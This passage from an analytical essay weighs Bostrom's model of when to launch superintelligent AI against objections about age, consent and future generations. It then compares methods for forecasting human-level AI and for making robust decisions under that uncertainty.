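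People lose less by waiting to launch AI if their lives can be extended without it. If medicine doubled average remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the risk at which the formula favors launching would fall from 19% to 10%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, it would take about 15 years to reach 10%, six years longer than to reach 19%.

But doubling remaining life expectancy would be an enormous achievement. By the eight-year rule, adding 40 years would require cutting death rates at every age by about 97%. Halving death rates would raise the best wait only from 9.4 years to just under 11. So only a breakthrough against ageing, not ordinary medical progress, would change the answer much.

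Bostrom examines an extreme case in which the annual death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is available. The table uses the scenario with four stages of safety progress and assumes AGI is available now.

| Initial risk | Pause with normal death rates, 3% discounting | Pause with very low death rates, 3% discounting | Pause with very low death rates, 1.5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
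| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

Almost abolishing death makes no difference at a 20% risk with 3% discounting. One reason is that most of the safety progress comes in the first 1.3 years, so waiting longer achieves little. The other is that impatience reduces the value of future benefits by 3% a year and the chance of dying reduces it by 2.5%, so removing the danger of death removes less than half of the reason to hurry. At lower discount rates, people become much more patient.

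The model also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, so even people who never died would eventually want to launch. If longer life were the only benefit and medicine had already provided it, m₀ would equal m₁ and the formula would put the risk worth taking at zero. People should then wait for as long as waiting made AI safer.

The prospect of better medicine could change the best date for AI before any treatment saves a life. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years for AI, because they would be no more likely to die in that time than during a wait of less than ten years today. Wood gives the same reason for thinking that a successful mouse experiment could make people less eager to rush.

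A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his results more than most of what he models in detail. The criticism is fair, but an estimate might not change his results much, because LEAP's experts expect life expectancy to rise far too little by 2100 to double the years people have left.

### Old and young

The formula can also show how much people's interests differ by age. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Assume that people have a 1% chance of dying at age 60, roughly the American figure, and that this chance doubles every eight years. Someone who cares only about their own life expectancy should want the following:

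| Age today | Best time to launch | Risk at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | In 28 years | 3% |
| 40 | In 18 years | 7% |
| 60 | In 10 years | 18% |
| 80 | In 2 years | 39% |

These dates can't be reconciled. If the world waits 28 years to launch AI, nearly everyone who is now 80 will be dead. If it launches AI in two years, 20-year-olds face a 39% chance of dying for a benefit they could probably get later at a 3% risk.

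Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people have little time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. On average, people in poor countries are younger than people in rich countries but still have fewer years left.

One might object that people over 70 have already had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful AI could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives as they are, but it doesn't explain why a young person should have to take a large risk now to save them.

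Family ties might soften the conflict between old and young. Many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and many young people would accept an earlier one for their parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But old people may have more political power. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online commentary on the paper, points out that they dominate Western politics and have an extra reason to want an early launch.

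### Future generations

Bostrom's model leaves out everyone who might live after us. He made the impersonal case, which counts these people, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). There he argued that delaying space colonisation is a huge loss, because resources that could support enormous numbers of people go unused. But extinction would be far worse, because it would eliminate a future that could last billions of years, of which a delay wastes only a tiny fraction. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

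If the future could last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. On this view, individual deaths hardly affect the best date for human-level AI, and waiting is dangerous mainly because something else, such as an engineered pandemic, could destroy humanity first.

The timing rule still works if m₀ stands for the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and m₁ is close to zero, which assumes that a superintelligence would remove those other dangers. If m₀ is 0.1%, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is 0.9%. That takes 38 years if the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If m₀ is 1%, humanity should launch when the AI risk reaches 8.7%, after about 17 years.

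McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that delay tends to help when the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to hurt when it is low. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

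But the impersonal view doesn't always favour caution. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. If such AIs were conscious and their happiness counted as much as ours, human extinction would not destroy all the value of the future. People who doubt that the AIs would be conscious, or reject the idea that their happiness would count as much as ours, still have a strong reason to wait.

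### Do people want only more years?

Häggström accuses Bostrom of making reckless advice look like a neutral calculation. He objects that the model leaves out what people want, including the many who care about future generations. He thinks most people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1%. He has no survey to prove this, but the model needs evidence about people's preferences and has very little of it.

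Bostrom answered similar criticism online, saying that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but that it could be part of a more complex view and was worth working out separately. This defence is reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but readers could easily mistake the paper's slogan and surgery comparison for practical advice.

Another commenter tested how much a little unselfishness changes the model's results. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a selfish person should wait eight months and can then expect to live 1,120 years. If people would give up 10% of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and still expect to live 1,008 years. In every case in Bostrom's basic table, giving up 10% allowed a wait of at least four years.

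Commentators disagree about whether people would make this sacrifice. One defender of the paper argued that ordinary behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, pointing to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change. He also cited a study in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. A critic replied that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if nobody alive suffered. Both could be right, since people may care about humanity's survival without caring much about how many people live in the year 3000. Even a moderate concern for survival is enough to justify a longer wait.

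### Consent

A company that launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of billions of people who had never agreed to it, whereas a surgeon risks only the life of a patient who has given permission. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doesn't demand unanimous consent, since that would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

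In reply to a related objection, Bostrom said that one can study the consequences of different launch dates without saying who should choose between them. That is true, but it does not answer Häggström's main point, which is that raising everyone's life expectancy would not give a company the right to launch.

Consent might also change the launch date. By the calculation in the last table, a 30-year-old, close to the world's median age, should want to wait about 23 years. Even a vote among purely selfish people could therefore favour waiting much longer than the nine years in Bostrom's example. But old and sick people could complain that they had never agreed to wait, so a vote would make the decision more legitimate but not fair to everyone.

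### The assumed lifespan

Nobody knows whether a successful AI would let people live for 1,400 years, but the best date does not depend heavily on this. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait nine years if success would give them 1,400 more years, 14 if it would give them 100, and about 20 if it would give them 60. A 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60 would mean a wait of 11 years, because the average gain would still be 194 years.

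That last result is a strength but also a weakness, because it lets a small chance of an enormous lifespan determine how much risk everyone should take. The same problem arose for individuals deciding how carefully to live.

The model also assumes that everyone would get the treatments. If only billionaires did, average life expectancy would hardly rise, and almost nobody would have a selfish reason to accept the risk. Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to enslave or torture people. Bostrom's numbers don't include this possibility, and it is another reason to wait if more time would make it less likely.

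### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have approached the same problem by asking how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

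A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and stopping it freezes incomes and ends the risk. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in a year. The planner should keep AI running until that ratio reaches ten, because at that point 10% growth only just makes up for a 1% risk of losing everything.

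If every doubling of income makes people happier by the same amount (a risk aversion of 1), the planner should stop after 40 years, when incomes have risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much happiness as the one before (a risk aversion of 2), the planner should stop after four and a half years, when incomes have risen 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

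Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, that a planner with risk aversion above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and the amount depends more on how much AI speeds up growth. Their risk-aversion parameter describes attitudes to money, so it doesn't conflict with Bostrom's 0.26, which describes attitudes to years of life.

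Longer life changes Jones's answer because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. When he lets AI reduce mortality as well as raise incomes, the planner accepts much more risk. Suppose the planner discounts the future at 1% a year and AI would cut annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%. The discounted value of a life would rise by a third, from 50 years to 67. That would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%, even if extra income were worthless. If medicine had already halved mortality without AI, and AI could lower it no further, this reason for taking the risk would disappear.

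## How should decisions be made when the date is so uncertain?

Nobody can predict the decade in which human-level AI will arrive, but many decisions would be the same whatever the date. The others need a probability for each period and a plan that can be changed. A single predicted year is a poor guide to these decisions, because two people who name the same year can have good reasons to plan differently.

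### A baseline from seventy years without success

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely to begin with. By the same reasoning, if something has not happened in any of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2).

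AI research became a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt at human-level AI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72. The chance that every year from 2027 to 2100 fails is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145

The chance of human-level AI by 2100 is therefore 74/145, or 51%.

Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that Laplace's rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Davidson keeps the rule but starts from a lower first-year chance of success, 1/N, which he takes from history. For example, he lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have reached, and the median one took 75 years. He favours a first-year chance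 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, but admits that all his arguments for these numbers are fairly weak.

With that change, the chance by 2100 becomes 74/(N + 143) if the count starts in 1956. In the last column of the table, the count starts in 2000 instead, which makes sense if you think earlier computers were too weak to give anyone a real chance of success.

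| Chance of success in the first year | By 2100, counting from 1956 | By 2100, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 7% |

The start date matters a lot only to someone who expected quick success. Someone in the bottom row never did, so seventy years of failure are no surprise to them, and it makes little difference how many of those years count.

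Davidson also tried counting attempts by the growth of research effort or computing. Both grow quickly, so a future decade contains many more attempts than a past one. This raised his central estimate for 2036, the year he concentrated on, from 4% to 8% using researchers and 15% using computing. He then averaged the different versions, giving less weight to those that implied success was likely long ago and some weight to the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. This gave a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, with low and high estimates of 5% and 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's work, puts the same forecast at about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050.

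These figures are meant to be what someone would estimate if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that nobody had succeeded yet. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of what AI can do. He says such a baseline is useless when better evidence exists, as when guessing the release date of an iPhone that Apple has already announced.

We have much better evidence now than in 2021, and the stronger you think it is, the less you need to argue about the baseline. Suppose, using an invented factor, that AI as capable as today's is ten times as likely in a world that gets human-level AI by 2100 as in one that doesn't. Multiplying the odds by ten turns Davidson's 17% into 67%, Laplace's 51% into 91% and the most sceptical 6% into 41%. If the factor were 100, all three would end up between 87% and 99%.

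### Multiplying the steps

A singularity requires more than human-level AI. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits it into three steps and multiplies their probabilities, estimating each one on the assumption that the step before it has happened.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
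| It quickly makes itself far more intelligent than people | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| This transforms the world beyond recognition | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Nielsen ruled out more extreme probabilities because giving a step a 1% or 99% chance meant claiming to understand it very well, and nobody did. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

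The first step, AGI by 2100, looks much more likely than it did in 2011. LEAP's experts now give it an 80% chance. Combining that with Nielsen's moderate ranges for the other two steps puts the probability of a singularity by 2100 between 5% and 51%. Fifteen years of progress have raised the bottom of the range but not the top, because most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after human-level AI.

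Estimating a probability in three steps is manageable, but estimates with more steps can go badly wrong. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the chance of passing all six about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

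Silver probably pictured the later stages in the world as he knew it in 2015, when he needed to picture one in which Trump had already won four times and was therefore a much stronger candidate. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know they should make this adjustment find it hard to make in full. He adds that people forget alternative routes to the same result, and that they avoid very high probabilities for fear of sounding overconfident. A little modesty at every step can add up to an extreme conclusion, since ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%.

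*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* is a chain of this kind. It multiplies the probabilities of steps in software, hardware and politics, which range from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. A critic objected that success in one area can make up for failure in another, since very efficient software would run on mediocre chips. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That gives 3%, when the right answer is 50%. A co-author replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier steps. That is the right method, but it works only if the paper raised the later probabilities enough.

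Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics ridiculous. In his blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the approach, arguing that it protects people from overoptimism by making them think through what has to happen. He is right that a guess with no steps is no better. Breaking an estimate into a few steps is a useful check, though with ten steps the method is mostly a way to get a small number.

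### Mixing models and updating them

The arguments over runaway progress and bottlenecks leave several models of the future plausible, each with its own dates. You can give each model a weight and average their forecasts. This invented example uses three models. In the fast model, AI improves its successors quickly. In the steady model, progress continues at an ordinary pace. In the barrier model, something fundamental blocks human-level AI.

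| Model | Weight now | Human-level AI by 2040 | By 2100 | Weight if nothing has happened by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 95% | 98% | 4% |
| Steady | 40% | 30% | 75% | 57% |
| Barrier | 20% | 3% | 15% | 39% |
| Mixture | 100% | 51% | 72% | – |

The mixture gives a 72% chance of human-level AI by 2100 (0.4 × 98% + 0.4 × 75% + 0.2 × 15%). The fast model gives only a 5% chance that 2040 passes without human-level AI. If that happens, the fast model's weight drops from 40% to 4%, the barrier model's nearly doubles, and the chance of human-level AI by 2100 falls to 44%.

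A forecaster can update long before 2040. Suppose the AI progress seen in 2028 is four times as likely under the fast model as under the other two. The chance by 2040 then rises from 51% to 75%, and the chance by 2100 from 72% to 86%. If the evidence is equally strong in the other direction, they fall to 32% and 61%. A couple of years of evidence can therefore change the 2040 estimate more than the 2100 estimate. The 2100 estimate depends heavily on how much weight the barrier deserves. Raising that weight to 40%, and lowering the others to 30% each, would lower the 2100 estimate to 58%.

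### What a median year hides

As the first section explained, forecasters who share a median can disagree about 2100. They can also react differently if the median year passes without human-level AI. This mixture has a median just before 2040, and if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, the chance it gives for arrival by 2100 falls to 44%. Someone with a median of 2040 who thinks the chance of arrival is the same in every year until it happens would still put the chance by 2100 at 95%.

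Toby Ord makes a similar point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policy maker who understood this forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, and that this would be a better summary than "four years". Most people take a named year as a deadline, so they may dismiss the forecast when that year passes.

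Adamczewski combined the answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers differently. He pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, fitted curves that pass exactly through each respondent's answers, and used the median respondent's probability for each year.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
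| Adamczewski's method, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The curve fitting makes little difference overall, though it can badly distort one person's view. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the original curve turned it into 99.98%.

The choice of average matters more, especially when opinion is split. Many respondents put the chance that all occupations will be automated by 2100 close to 0%, and many others put it close to 100%. Suppose six people say 5% and four say 95%. The mean is 41% and the median is 5%. If two of the sceptics switch to 95%, the mean rises to 59% but the median jumps to 95%. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

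I think one advantage of using the mean rather than the median to make decisions is that the mean takes minority views into account, as the three models clearly show.

The median of the three models is the steady model, 30% by 2040 and 75% by 2100. A plan based on that median would ignore the danger in the fast model, even though the planner gives that model 40% weight.

Adamczewski also recommends quoting two years with their probabilities instead of a single year, for example that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. Of the seven articles he checked that quoted the survey's dates for full automation, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later one.

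### Scenarios and triggers

In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could do the same for AI that arrives early, late or in an unexpected form. The report considers trends in computing and investment to be fairly robust signals and predictions of a specific year to be weak ones.

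They also want planners to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Their triggers include AI that completes several-week software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR has found agents finishing some software projects that would take experts weeks, so the first trigger was arguably met within a year of publication.

But the same report also warns against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed each time. Experts argue about what a milestone means even as AI passes it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads to a review rather than a fixed response. Officials can easily ignore a review, so a trigger needs a named person who must act on it and report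 by a set date.

Forecasts would also be more useful if they covered the effects of decisions. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030 whether a new law would change anything, but might be able to tell from separate forecasts with and without the law. Forecasts can even change the outcome. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet, and predictions of early AI may similarly attract the money that makes them come true.

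### The best bet or the safest plan?

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each plan and choosing the plan with the highest total. The main alternative is to look for a robust plan, one that does tolerably well in every plausible scenario.

One way to measure a plan's robustness is by regret, which is how much worse it does in a given scenario than the best plan for that scenario. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this to climate policy and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A stricter rule picks the plan with the best worst case, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that it is often too conservative. If every plan does badly in one scenario,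 the stricter rule compares plans on that scenario alone, however much they differ in others.

Here is how the rules work for a government with three plans. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Plan | AI in 2030 | AI in 2060 | AI after 2100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme now | 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Wait and see | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Build capacity and review it every year | 70 | 80 | 80 | 30 |

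The third plan is not the best in any scenario, but it has by far the smallest regret. It often has the highest expected value too. Suppose the government assigns some probability to 2030 and splits the rest evenly between 2060 and after 2100. The third plan then has the highest expected value whenever the probability of 2030 is between about 18% and 62%. The emergency programme is better above that range, and waiting is better below it.

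Supporters of robust plans object that calculating expected value requires probabilities nobody has. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, say that trying to maximise expected value without them may be self-deceptive. They would first decide what result is good enough and then choose the plan that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two difficulties with this approach. First, a plan that succeeds in most scenarios is attractive only if those scenarios are reasonably likely, so counting scenarios may implicitly rely on probabilities. They think supporters may be able to answer this objection. Second, it is unclear why anyone should settle for a "good enough" plan when they could look for the most robust one available. They suggest defending that choice by analogy with approval voting, in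 which people tick every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most ticks wins.

Another weakness of regret is that it ignores probability. A scenario with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with an even chance, so whoever chooses the scenarios can decide the result.

It makes sense to use both methods for AI timelines, because we know too little to trust an exact probability for 2030 but enough to say that it is neither one in a million nor 99%. A planner can calculate expected value across the range of credible probabilities and see where the best plan changes. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that compared policies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The study then mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage.

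### One person's choices

A 40-year-old might wonder whether to keep saving a tenth of her income for retirement at 67. If she does, and human-level AI arrives in 2030 and makes everyone so rich that savings are pointless, she will have given up about five months' income unnecessarily. If she stops saving and human-level AI doesn't arrive before she retires, she will have about four years' income less than if she had kept saving, assuming a return of 3% a year after inflation. The second mistake is much worse, and the three-model mixture gives a roughly 45% chance that human-level AI won't have arrived by the time she retires. Saving could matter even more if AI came early but lowered wages, or if medicine gave her more years to pay for.

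Career choices depend more on the date. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving sooner. So a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, a smaller loss than people tend to assume. On the mixture, a project that pays off only in 2040 keeps about half its value, so it has to be twice as good as a quick alternative. That isn't rare, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

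There is also a case for the quick alternative. Ord points out that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an extra person matters more today. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Broad Timelines* accepted the wide range of dates but still thought most people should concentrate on the early ones. Another replied that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify pushing ahead. A field can prepare for both 2030 and 2060 more easily than one person can, because some of its members can work on urgent problems while others train students or start new lines of research.

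Healthy living makes sense whatever the date, but the case for trying an unproven anti-ageing treatment depends on when AI is expected to produce a tested one. An 80-year-old who expects that within a few years has good reason to wait, while one who doesn't expect it before 2100 has less to lose by trying the unproven treatment.

### One government's choices

Sarma and colleagues think the common argument that governments should plan for early AI is too simple. It holds that preparing too late would be a disaster, while preparing too early would only waste some money. But rules that come too early can also protect large companies from new competitors and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened as a result. Taken to extremes, the argument would justify almost any amount of spending. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each policy to its own kind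 of evidence.

Security policy should assume that AI will come early, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. Support for research should stay steady, since building laboratories and training people takes years. Help for workers can grow as jobs disappear, but governments have to build in advance the system for delivering it.

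| Decision | AI in 2030 | AI in 2060 | AI after 2100 | Does the date matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement saving at 40 | Continue | Continue | Continue | Hardly |
| Exercise and not smoking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten years of training for work on AI safety | Probably too late | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, but less urgent | Yes |
| Unproven anti-ageing treatment at 80 | Wait for a tested one | Gamble is easier to justify | Gamble is easier to justify | Yes |
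| Government experts who can test AI | Hire now | Hire now | Still useful | Hardly |
| Strict limits on the most capable AI | Now | Prepare, then tighten as abilities grow | Mostly a cost for now | Yes |
| Unemployment insurance and retraining | Expand at once | Build now, expand when jobs go | Normal upkeep | For the size, not for the system |

Some policies can adjust automatically. Denmark ties its pension age to life expectancy, so its government doesn't have to predict when, or whether, medicine will slow ageing. Unemployment benefits could be set to last longer whenever unemployment passes a certain level, whether AI causes the rise in 2030 or in 2070.

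Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions they recommend won't be ready if human-level AI arrives in the next two or three years. A government that takes that possibility seriously should start with what it can finish in months, such as hiring people who can test AI and getting access to new models before release.
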